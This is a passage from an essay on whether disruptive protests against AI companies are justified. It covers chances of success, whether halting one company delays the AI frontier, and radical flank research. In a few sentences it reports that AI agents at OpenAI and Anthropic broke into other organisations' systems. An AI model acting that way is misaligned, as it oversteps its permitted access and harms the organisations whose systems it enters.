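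Daniel Statman proposed a solution in 2008, arguing that such a victim succeeds in protecting her honour by resisting, even though she fails to stop the attack. Joseph Bowen later criticised this solution.

Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, defends the prevailing view that a person may defend herself even when her prospects are poor, but a country may not go to war when its prospects are poor. Uniacke thinks the condition on war rests on assumptions about political authority and responsibility that do not apply to an individual. She does set a minimum for individuals, which Husak (2018) quotes in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*. Someone who does not believe that her force can fend off the threat even "to some extent" needs a justification other than self-defence.

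A blockader resembles the lone victim in some ways and the government in others. Nobody orders her to sit in front of a door, so if she goes to jail for a hopeless protest, she has chosen that risk herself. Organisers who recruit her should still be honest about the odds. But the woman in Frowe's example harms only her attacker, while a blockade also delays cleaners, visitors and neighbours who did not volunteer.

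Those people are not liable, so activists need a lesser-evil justification for burdening them. A protest with no chance of achieving anything cannot be justified this way, however brave the protesters are. The victim's permission to resist therefore helps activists much more if their protest burdens only themselves and the people responsible for the danger.

### A separate minimum or a part of proportionality?

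The success condition might set a minimum probability of success that every act must reach, whatever is at stake. Or the probability might matter only as part of the proportionality calculation, as Hurka thinks, so that a valuable enough aim can make up for a low chance of success.

Two hypothetical sit-ins show how these readings can give different results. Suppose that each sit-in takes up 300 hours of other people's time, that neither aim would come about without the protest, and that the minimum probability is 10%.

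| Aim of the sit-in | Chance of success | Value of the aim in hours | Expected benefit in hours | Reaches the minimum? | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law requiring safety tests | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| A one-page summary of a company's tests | 60% | 400 | 240 | Yes | No |

The sit-in for the law seems easier to defend. A rescue team may reasonably close a road to search for a missing child even with only a 2% chance of finding her. People who require a minimum chance of success don't need to defend the sit-in for the summary, because they usually require proportionality as well.

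The best argument for a separate minimum is that, in practice, it makes activists argue about whether the protest will work, however much they value the aim. A minimum also suits decisions that leaders make for other people, such as sending soldiers into battle.

Activists can get round a minimum chance of success by choosing a tiny aim. Padlocking a door is quite likely to make the local news, so a group that defines success as news coverage will nearly always pass. The minimum also has to apply to how much the protest raises the chance of success. If a law already has a 40% chance of passing, a sit-in that leaves it at 40% has done nothing to help it pass.

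Hurka's reading is therefore the better test of whether an act is justified. A low probability of success is still a reason for caution, because the lower it is, the more the case for the act depends on a guess about the value of the aim.

### What AI protests could achieve and what they have achieved

An AI protest could succeed in many ways short of a global ban. The table shows how a blockade might bring about each result, and the evidence up to December 2026.

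| Possible success | How a blockade might bring it about | Documented result |
|---|---|---|
| International ban | Public pressure pushes governments to negotiate | No ban |
| National or state law | Publicity gives legislators a reason to act | Several AI laws, but no evidence that blockades produced them |
| Delayed project | Staff cannot get to work, or the company diverts effort to security | No reported delay to an AI system |
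| Company commitment | The company wants to end bad publicity or calm its staff | No reported commitment in response to a blockade |
| News coverage | A chained door and arrests make a story | Coverage of the blockades, arrests and trial |
| New recruits | People hear of the protest and join | Larger crowds in 2026, for which there are several possible reasons |
| Court hearing | Arrests lead to a trial at which experts testify | One trial, at which Stuart Russell testified and the jury convicted |

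The documented successes are news coverage and a hearing, neither of which is the activists' ultimate aim. Under Hurka's rule about relevant benefits, they count only if they help to achieve the just cause. Suppose a blockade has an 80% chance of making the news, the news has a 1% chance of winning over an undecided senator, and her vote has a 5% chance of deciding whether a bill passes. The blockade then has a 0.04% chance, or one in 2,500, of producing a law by that route. An organiser who says that four out of five blockades succeed is counting news coverage as success.

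It is also hard to know how much coverage a blockade adds. Stop AI's sit-in at Anthropic coincided with the company's stock market debut, which had already given reporters a reason to be there, and with a lawful rally outside the same building. The fair measure of the sit-in's coverage is how much more people heard about the dangers of AI than they would have heard from the rally alone, so a report that mentions only the arrests adds little.

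Guido Reichstadter hoped that day would be the first step towards mass action, but the attendance figures do not yet show that it was. More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic, compared with about 20 at Wynd Kaufmyn's speech after her sentencing, but nobody knows how many came because of a blockade. The break-ins by AI agents that summer and the growing political argument about AI could also have drawn them.

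Activists have a stronger claim to success when they stop some harm for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tree-hugging, which can delay logging and so protect an ecosystem for longer, even if the loggers eventually win. Delaying a dangerous training run might also count, unless a rival did the work instead. Protesters cannot count OpenAI's pauses in training as successes, because those came after the company's own security incidents.

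A trial can change the law as well as bring publicity. Brownlee tells how Henry Morgentaler, a Canadian doctor, openly provided abortions in the 1970s and 1980s and persuaded three juries that they were medically necessary. In 1988 Canada's Supreme Court upheld his acquittal, which decriminalised abortion. Morgentaler was breaking the law he opposed, whereas Kaufmyn did not object to the law of trespass, so even an acquittal would not have restricted AI development.

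### Why companies sometimes give way

Companies have made commitments about AI under pressure, though mostly from people whose work they needed. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 followed a letter signed by about 3,000 of its employees. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, also describes a boycott of the Korean university KAIST that year. Fifty signatories refused to work with any part of KAIST because they feared one of its centres was helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

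Belfield attributes much of this success to bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side's interests if it refuses to agree. Companies were competing for a small supply of AI researchers and could not easily replace those who left. A retired teacher protesting outside a company's office has no labour to withhold. She might still influence the company by persuading its researchers, but that would depend on what they think of her protest.

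Even employee protests sometimes fail. Google staff also campaigned against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, but according to Pi and colleagues, the protests were ineffective because the contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services. The chance of success therefore depends partly on whether the target is free to give way, and activists can often find that out before choosing a target.

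Pi and colleagues classify the outcome of the 2023 letter calling for a pause as minimal or unresolved. They point to two obstacles it shared with the Nimbus campaign: the harm had not yet happened, and the demand threatened the target's core interests. Disputes ended much faster when the harm was immediate and the institution had an easy alternative. The 2020 dispute over British exam grades set by an algorithm, for instance, ended that year when the government replaced them with teachers' assessments.

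For cases like the pause letter, Pi and colleagues suggest first gathering evidence and seeking procedural safeguards. By that reasoning, a protest for published safety tests is more likely to succeed than one for an end to AI development. Their 43 cases can't be used to estimate how much more likely, because the researchers chose well-documented and mostly prominent disputes rather than a representative sample.

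Activists who win a commitment from an AI company should count it as a partial success until someone can check that the company has kept it. For example, people in Idaho won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace an unfair formula for setting disability care budgets. By 2026 the state had still not fully done so.

### One blockade or a whole campaign

Rosa Parks could not have ended bus segregation just by staying in her seat. But her arrest helped to trigger a year-long boycott by 40,000 people, Brownlee recounts, and in 1956 the Supreme Court ruled that segregated buses were unconstitutional. Her protest looks hopeless if judged by itself, but very effective as part of the campaign. AI activists can fairly ask for their protests to be judged as part of a campaign too. However, we remember Parks because her protest worked, and most single acts of defiance do not lead to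 anything so large.

To see how to divide a campaign's effect among its acts, suppose that 50 sit-ins together raise the chance of a safety law by five percentage points. The law is again worth 100,000 hours, so the campaign's expected benefit is 5,000 hours. If each sit-in takes 25 hours from other people, the total harm is 1,250 hours and the campaign is proportionate. Divided equally, the benefit is 100 hours per sit-in, which also seems to justify the harm each one does.

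But the sit-ins may not contribute equally. Suppose the first five make the news and produce four of the five percentage points, while the other 45 produce one point between them. Each of the first five is then worth 800 hours, and each later one is worth only about 22, less than the 25 hours of harm it does, so the activists should have stopped after five. Dividing the credit equally is fair, but anyone deciding whether to hold another sit-in should ask what that one would add.

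If a campaign has to reach a threshold, a single sit-in may add nothing or a great deal. Suppose legislators will hold a hearing worth 10,000 hours once there have been 20 sit-ins, and not before.

- If there will be only five others, one more achieves nothing.
- If there will be exactly 19 others, one more secures the hearing and is worth the full 10,000 hours.
- If there will be 20 others anyway, one more is wasted.

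When exactly 20 sit-ins take place, the organisers of each can truthfully say that the hearing would not have happened without theirs. Adding those claims together would count one hearing 20 times. To judge the whole campaign, we count the hearing once and compare it with the 500 hours of harm from all 20 sit-ins.

Activists rarely know where a threshold lies. If an organiser thinks the number of sit-ins needed to move the legislators is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, each sit-in up to the hundredth has a 1% chance of being the one that moves them. Its expected benefit is then 100 hours, so it is proportionate. But perhaps no number of sit-ins would be enough. If she gives only a one-in-ten chance that 100 or fewer would work, the expected benefit falls to 10 hours and the sit-in fails the test. The argument that any protest might be the decisive one is therefore good only if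 there is reason to think that an achievable number of protests would succeed.

Activists also need reason to believe that the rest of the campaign will happen. Stop AI's first series of blockades ended in February 2025, and its next well-documented one came 21 months later. A blockader cannot credit her protest with a share of what 50 protests would achieve when there may be only two or three. A single act can also harm a campaign. The attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home was not part of any group's campaign, yet both PauseAI and Stop AI had to answer for it.

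### What other campaigns suggest

Political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan did the best-known research on the kind of non-violent mass movement that Stop AI hopes to build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites their 2011 work to support the claim that non-violence is effective in campaigns to topple dictatorships or colonial powers.

That is good evidence against taking up arms, but much weaker evidence for blocking AI companies. A dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers to obey, and can fall when enough of them refuse. An AI company depends on its engineers, investors, customers and suppliers, and few of them have joined the protests. The AI marches are also far too small to make a country ungovernable.

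The research also makes the wrong comparison for Stop AI's purposes. Brownlee notes that civil resistance includes lawful action as well as civil disobedience, so a finding that non-violent campaigns work does not show that blockades work better than marches, strikes or boycotts. It also does not give the odds that a single blockade will succeed, because it measures the success of whole campaigns.

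The European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s are a closer match. They opposed a profitable new technology that had not caused an obvious disaster, and they won. In 1997 European governments began to ban GM crops that the European Union had approved. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products over the next two years. In June 1999 several governments refused to allow any new approvals, beginning a moratorium that lasted several years. Many of the protests were small. In one, activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company. This is encouraging for AI activists because it shows that a movement does not always need huge crowds.

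But the GM campaigners had advantages that AI activists mostly lack. Mad cow disease had alarmed people about their food in 1996, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made headlines a year later. Green parties sat in several governments. Each country could impose its own ban without waiting for a treaty, and shoppers could easily buy something else. AI activists want rules that bind the United States and China, and AI is now part of so many products that a boycott would be hard to organise.

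The comparison has become more favourable since PauseAI began. In 2023 it was hard to name a politician in power who wanted a pause. The Sanders bill has changed that, and the break-ins by AI agents might alarm the public as mad cow disease did. Both developments also help lawful campaigners, so they are not by themselves a reason to prefer a blockade.

Some GM activists also destroyed crops in companies' test fields. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The moratorium began during those years and gave companies less reason to run trials, so it is unclear how much of the fall the activists caused. These activists destroyed the thing they opposed, and the equivalent for AI would be sabotaging computing equipment. That would do far more harm than a sit-in and could easily drive away the movement's supporters.

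We cannot estimate how often such campaigns succeed from one victory. We would also need to count the movements against new technologies that failed, including those too small for anyone to have studied. The GM case shows that a protest movement can help to stop a technology for a time when governments, shops and consumers are also turning against it, but it is not evidence that a few dozen people can do so by blocking doors without that wider opposition.

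## Whether stopping one company changes anything in a race

If a blockade stopped all work at one AI company, its rivals would carry on. Replaceability is the claim that they would do the same work at about the same time. If that is true, even a complete shutdown of one company might not make anyone safer.

Stopping one company could make things worse. The company that takes the lead may be less careful, and the customers, investors and engineers who leave the blocked company may help it move faster. Protesters also tend to hold sit-ins where the police are likely to respond with a citation, so the pressure falls on companies in San Francisco and London and not on their competitors in China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument for building AI at all. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Gibson (2026) reprinted in *AI leaders join call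 for a slowdown in new developments*, he warns that holding back might simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### How far one halt can delay the frontier

The frontier is the most capable AI that anyone has built. Suppose several companies are heading for the same dangerous capability, and the leader will get there g weeks before the next company. If something halts the leader for d weeks, the world reaches that capability later by at most

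min(d, g)

which means the smaller of the two numbers. Say the nearest rival is seven weeks behind. If the leader loses six weeks, it still arrives first, six weeks late. If it loses 26 weeks, the rival arrives first and the world has gained only seven weeks. The other 19 weeks of the halt affect who is in front but not when the danger arrives.

| Who stops | For how long | Nearest company still working | Longest possible delay to the frontier |
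|---|---|---|---|
| The leader, because of a blockade | 3 hours | 7 weeks behind | 3 hours |
| The leader | 6 weeks | 7 weeks behind | 6 weeks |
| The leader | 26 weeks | 7 weeks behind | 7 weeks |
| The second company | 26 weeks | The leader | None |
| All American companies | 2 years | 6 to 12 months behind, in China | 6 to 12 months |
| Every company | 2 years | None | 2 years |

These are upper limits because a company can often make up lost time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model in November 2026 but continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to recover some of the delay.

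A three-hour blockade of the leading company would delay the frontier of AI development by three hours only if it stopped all of the company's work. Engineers can work from home and computers in distant data centres keep running, so the delay is practically nothing. A rival that is weeks behind could not take over in an afternoon, but it could if the leader were held up for months, which is a serious problem for activists who hope to cause a delay that long.

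### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of how capable AI models are. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some led by margins too small to be statistically meaningful.

The time a model spends in the lead can understate or overstate how far ahead its company is. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company led for about 28 weeks without a break. Time in the lead can also overstate the gap between companies. A company that always released its models one week before an equally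 good rival would lead all year, even though the rival could replace it within a week.

Even when companies are compared by their models' scores, the estimated gap between them depends on the method. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, on 23 April 2026. Anthropic nearly matched it on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0, so by release dates Anthropic was about seven weeks behind. But in April, Anthropic's best model with a score had trailed by five points, or about 16 weeks of progress at the rate the top score had been rising since the previous August.

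Public releases also don't show what companies have in reserve. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead" by doing so. If he is right, Anthropic may have been ahead while the index showed it behind.

Chinese companies are further back. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 152.7 in June 2026, slightly less than a Google model released seven months earlier. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run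 on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Once such a model is public, people can keep using it even if its developer's office is closed.

So g is probably between a few weeks and a few months if activists stop only the leading American company. Amodei thinks the world needs longer. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, provided companies use the time to make their systems safer.

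### Whether rivals slow down too

The formula assumes that rivals carry on as before, but they may react. If the nearest rival slows by s weeks in response, the longest possible delay becomes min(d, g + s). A rival might slow down because it no longer fears losing, because it had been copying the leader, or because whatever stopped the leader alarms it too. It might instead speed up to take the leader's customers, in which case s is negative.

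Companies could agree in advance to pause together. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that if one developer finds that its model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities, the others pause as well. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI laboratories should pause if they detected such capabilities. But competition law could obstruct such an agreement, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. A blockade would also not trigger this kind of scheme, because it produces no evidence about what a model can do.

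No such scheme existed in 2026, but several companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused training related to its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in the summer. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer M. G. Siegler (2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" by 19 August and compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, though he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. This is weak evidence that one company's pause causes another's, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so each had its own reasons to be careful.

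Amodei's essay of 12 September is a better test because he used it to ask rivals to respond. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?* adds that Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate, while Altman saw no need to wait for one.

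On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass human beings, which would rise as safety methods improve. Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

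| What Anthropic did or proposed | How rivals had responded by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gave outside evaluators employee-like access | OpenAI promised to do the same |
| Delayed training by at least six weeks | No rival appears to have announced a matching delay |
| Stopped using new frontier models for capability research for their first 14 days | No rival appears to have announced a matching rule |
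| Asked Congress to make such a wait compulsory, for 60 to 90 days | OpenAI called for limits but did not explain what role government should have |

Rivals copied the step that slowed them least. Google, whose AI chairman Demis Hassabis had backed Amodei in September, released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have trained those models earlier, so the releases do not prove that it ignored the call for restraint. Anthropic also released two models in November.

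Nobody outside Anthropic can verify its delay either. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to continue. The blockade of 19 November did not cause the delay, which Anthropic had already disclosed in the stock market prospectus it filed on 26 October.

Replaceability also affects a company's own decisions, as Anthropic's change of policy shows. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This policy is attractive because, under the formula, a company with a small lead gains the world little time by stopping. But if every company adopted it, none would pause in a close race, when they are most tempted to cut corners. The six-week delay in November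 suggests that Anthropic will sometimes slow down even when its rivals are only months away.

### When one concession becomes a rule for all

When one company makes a concession, it may become easier to demand the same from others. Amodei says this happens through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this idea but objects that a company racing to set a good example also encourages everyone else to race.

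Some safety practices are becoming common across the industry. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later. The agreement is part of the voluntary White House Accord, and the auditors may have much less access than the evaluators Amodei proposed, but it commits six rivals to the same timetable, which none of them could have achieved alone.

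A rule that binds every company could matter far more than the hours one company loses to a blockade. Suppose a law would delay all frontier developers by 30 days. A protest that raised the chance of that law by one in 240 would produce an expected delay of three hours, as much as a blockade that stopped all the leading company's work for three hours. If that blockade also lowered the law's chances by one in 240, it would cancel its own benefit. A blockade's effect on the chances of a common rule therefore deserves more attention than the hours of work it prevents.

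### Does replaceability excuse a company?

Replaceability is a practical objection to protest, but companies can also use it as a moral excuse by arguing that they do no wrong in building what their rivals would build anyway.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his first examples in the Polish translation (Glover 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) is a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

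Glover also imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. At first each bandit steals one bowl. On a later raid each takes a single bean from every bowl, so the villagers still go hungry, but no villager can notice the loss caused by any one bandit. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) calls this case "Baked Bean Bandits" and pairs it with Glover's Principle of Divisibility, under which each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if that share is imperceptible.

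The principle is an effective answer to a company's claim that its contribution to the danger is too small to matter. It is less effective when the company is truly replaceable. The villagers keep a hundred beans if one bandit stays at home, but if the weapons scientist does, someone else will build the same weapon for his country.

Competitors can rarely replace an AI company immediately. A leader that is seven weeks ahead brings the danger forward by up to seven weeks. If AI is going to kill everyone, and it arrives seven weeks earlier, eight billion people would lose about a billion years of life in total, equivalent to about 27 million lives of 40 years. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is 2.7 million such lives. The company can reply that it also brings the benefits forward. If advanced AI would prevent six million deaths a year, having it seven weeks sooner would save about 800,000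 people. Both numbers are much smaller than they would be if nobody else were building AI, but neither is zero.

A company that keeps racing also makes it harder for others to stop. In Pomona College's notes, Glover contrasts a person who stops helping to push a car, and so makes everyone else work harder, with a person who doesn't vote, and so burdens nobody. The notes add that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An AI company that keeps racing adds to that pressure, so it resembles the person who stops pushing. If three companies each say they must continue because the other two will, each is using a situation it helps to create as its excuse.

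People can also abuse the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* observes that most of those who took part in torture and death camps could truthfully have said this. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes the worry that people would rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference. One solution discussed in Glover's paper is to keep such reasoning "esoteric", so that few people know of it, but the whole AI industry already knows the argument.

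Politicians often defend arms sales in the same way. They argue that selling weapons to an oppressive regime leaves its victims no worse off, because they would have suffered anyway. The philosopher James Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, he replies that such sales often do leave the victims worse off. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* criticises exporters who intend to sell whether or not the sale makes a difference, since they cannot honestly say they are selling because it makes none.

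This suggests testing AI companies by asking whether they would stop if their rivals had to stop too. Amodei can cite his request for a law that would also bind Anthropic. Brockman has a weaker case because he has funded a network that supports light regulation, although he now says AI needs limits.

Many companies make a different claim, that the world is safer with them in the lead than with someone worse. This implies that the company's presence changes the outcome, so it needs evidence that the company is more careful and that its position in the race matters. thezvi notes that Amodei admits a company can also set a good example from second place, in which case a company doesn't have to be first to be careful.

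### Does it count against a protester?

A company has to justify what it adds to a danger, and it may be wrong to take part in a dangerous race even if blocking its door achieves nothing. But the blockaders must still justify the burden they impose on cleaners, visitors and neighbours. If a rival would fill the gap at once, they have imposed that burden without gaining any time, and the company's bad excuse would not justify doing so.

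Protesters can use Glover's principle to claim credit for small contributions. If a hundred protests together delay AI by a month, each deserves some credit, however little it would achieve alone. But if a rival does all the work those protests prevent, they cause no delay for which any of them could take credit. Activists who make this argument must therefore first show that the protests together delay AI.

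If rivals would take over a blocked company's work, that is a strong objection to a blockade meant to delay the company. It is a much weaker objection to a blockade meant to win a rule for every company, because the rule would stop the rivals too.

### Which company, or which government?

According to Morgan, Reichstadter's chalkboard outside Anthropic in September 2025 read "Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" Anthropic could leave the race but not stop it, so his demand shows why the choice of target matters.

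The most careful company may be the easiest to persuade. Its employees are more likely to share the protesters' fears, and protesters can quote its own warnings. If it adopts a good practice, others may follow. But a long blockade of that company would also do the most to help a less careful one take the lead. And if companies that admit danger attract the most protests, companies could learn to keep quiet about it. It is therefore reasonable to ask a careful company for something rivals can easily copy, such as publishing safety tests, but unwise to try to stop its work by force of numbers.

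Stopping a single company can directly delay the frontier only if that company is the leader, since halting the second company does not delay the first. But the leader can change within weeks, and outsiders may not know who it is, so a campaign that takes months to organise could easily target the wrong company.

Activists could avoid favouring any company by asking each one to promise publicly to stop if the others do. Tech Trenches dismisses a similar pledge from Anthropic as one "that never has to be kept", on the grounds that some rival will always refuse. The promise would still have some value, because a company that had made it could no longer use its rivals as a reason to oppose a law that bound them all.

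Governments are the best target for anyone who wants a pause or a ban. Amodei says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Based on his estimate of the gap with China, a law that stopped every American company could delay the frontier by up to six to 12 months. Stopping the leader alone would delay it by perhaps seven weeks, while an agreement that included China could delay it for longer than a US law. Critics such as David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, see Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture, in which a leading company writes the rules to keep out competitors. Protesters have less to gain from such rules than Anthropic does, so they may be more credible advocates for them.

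Targeting the government does not by itself justify disruption. A sit-in at a legislature still burdens other people, and protesters can reach legislators lawfully. But its organisers would at least be appealing to people who could stop all the companies in their country and negotiate with the governments that control the rest.

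## Whether disruptive protest wins support or loses it

A blockade can help win a law that binds every AI company only if it changes what voters, officials or employees do. Blockaders hope to win people over, but critics expect them to put people off and reduce support for groups such as PauseAI that have never held a blockade. When a movement's more radical group raises or lowers support for its moderate groups, sociologists call this a "radical flank effect".

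### How a radical group can help or harm moderates

A radical group that padlocks doors can help moderates by making their petitions look reasonable in comparison. It can also draw attention that moderates then use. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits them with making home insulation a much bigger public issue. Insulate Britain said its direct action had failed, although more moderate groups made progress and policy changed.

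Bargaining pressure doesn't depend on public opinion. A company or government tired of disruption may offer moderates a deal to avoid dealing with radicals. This works only if the radicals can cause serious trouble, which a few dozen people outside an office cannot yet do.

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). He concluded that the more radical black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones. He counted Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as radical, so a radical flank need not be violent. But donations may have grown for other reasons, and radicals sometimes appear because moderates are already doing well.

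The most obvious harm from disruptive protest is guilt by association. Anton Leicht warns that a popular movement would expose reasonable AI safety organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Disruption can also lead people to argue about the protesters instead of the danger. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* advises climate activists that a protest people see as legitimate is more likely to keep attention on the substance. Finally, radicals can provoke repression that also affects moderates.

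### What disruption does to the radicals and their cause

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments on protests that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they recruited hundreds of Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and measured their reactions to stories about protests. In all six, participants supported a movement less when its activists used more extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five, they also supported its central cause less.

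The result held for causes on the left and the right, and largely regardless of participants' existing views. Participants tended to see the extreme protests as immoral, and they felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less.

In the notes *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden, who co-wrote the Just Stop Oil research described below, objects that these experiments make every participant read about a protest, whereas in real life a disruptive protest usually reaches far more people than a non-disruptive one. Suppose 100,000 people hear about a march and 1% of them become supporters, a gain of 1,000. If a million people hear about a blockade and only 0.5% become supporters, the gain is 5,000. But if 0.5% turn against the cause instead, it loses 5,000 supporters. Ozden's objection therefore supports blockades only if they win over more people than they alienate.

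A French experiment suggests that disruptive protest may lose support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, tested a representative sample of 8,001 citizens. Participants learned about a peaceful march, an office building occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who learned about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists and of climate policies such as a carbon tax, and less willing to join the climate movement. The losses grew as the tactics became more extreme, so the office occupation, which is the closest of the four to what AI protesters do, presumably reduced support less than the harsher tactics did.

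A German experiment was more reassuring. For *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave 1,698 people one of three versions of a news story about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the activists demonstrated in a park, and in the other two they blocked the street next to it. These options closely resemble the choice police gave the OpenAI blockaders between staying at the door and moving to the pavement.

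Joly and colleagues found that average approval of protesters' actions fell from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale when the protesters blocked the street, and to 5.6 when a driver also attacked them. Support for their demands hardly changed. The researchers conclude that obstruction is unlikely to persuade the undecided, but may be worth the risk because it attracts attention and puts pressure on the authorities without driving supporters away.

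Their sample came from social media and a mailing list, was 67% male and leaned left, so it may have included many people whose views on climate policy were hard to change. The larger, representative French sample is better evidence about the general public, but the French study is a preprint and may change in peer review. German readers had already heard a great deal about climate blockades, and 23% of the people who read about the peaceful demonstration in the park later said that the activists had blocked a street. People may associate a movement with blockades even when it protests peacefully.

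People can exaggerate how much disruptive protest reduces their support for a cause. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said that disruptive protests reduced their support for action on climate change, and only 13% said the protests increased it. Yet reminding some respondents of such protests did not shift their beliefs about climate change. In a 2020 American experiment by Dylan Bugden, which Joly and colleagues cite, civil disobedience increased support for the climate movement, but only among Democrats and independents who accepted that humans cause climate change.

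### What disruption does for the moderates

Two of the researchers who found that extreme tactics backfire also co-wrote *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which found that moderate groups can benefit from a radical flank. The paper reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read about one group, whose tactics and demands varied, and then all read the same description of a moderate group.

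In the first experiment, the radical animal rights activists blocked traffic, kept people out of meat companies' offices and threw blood and entrails on delivery trucks, and some advocated violence. In the second, climate activists damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was higher after people had read about radical tactics (5.25 versus 5.01 in the first experiment and, on a different scale, 73.2 versus 69.3 in the second).

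Researchers compare studies that use different scales by calculating *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Both gains have a *d* of about 0.14, which means the average person who read about radical tactics supported the moderates more than about 56% of the other readers did. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radicals fell by about 0.5, more than three times as much as support for the moderates rose. Neither experiment found any change in support for the wider cause or its policies.

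Radical tactics helped moderates, while radical demands made little difference to them. But radical demands greatly reduced support for the radicals themselves. In the animal rights experiment, support was 4.46 for a group that wanted better farms and 2.53 for one that wanted people to stop using animals altogether, a larger gap than the one between moderate and radical tactics. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban may therefore lose it more support than its sit-ins do, without making PauseAI look any more reasonable.

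Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about both within minutes. People who heard about the groups weeks apart might remember only that some activists threw stones.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) independently tested a similar idea in *The Radical Flank* and got two different results. In each study, participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups that were both peaceful, both violent or one of each. They then said whether they would protest with each group, donate to it or share its posts.

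The first study involved 485 people in Britain and a dispute over sustainable catering at a university. Support for the peaceful group was higher when the other group was violent (*d* = 0.50). The comparison did not reduce support for the violent group by a statistically significant amount (*d* = 0.19).

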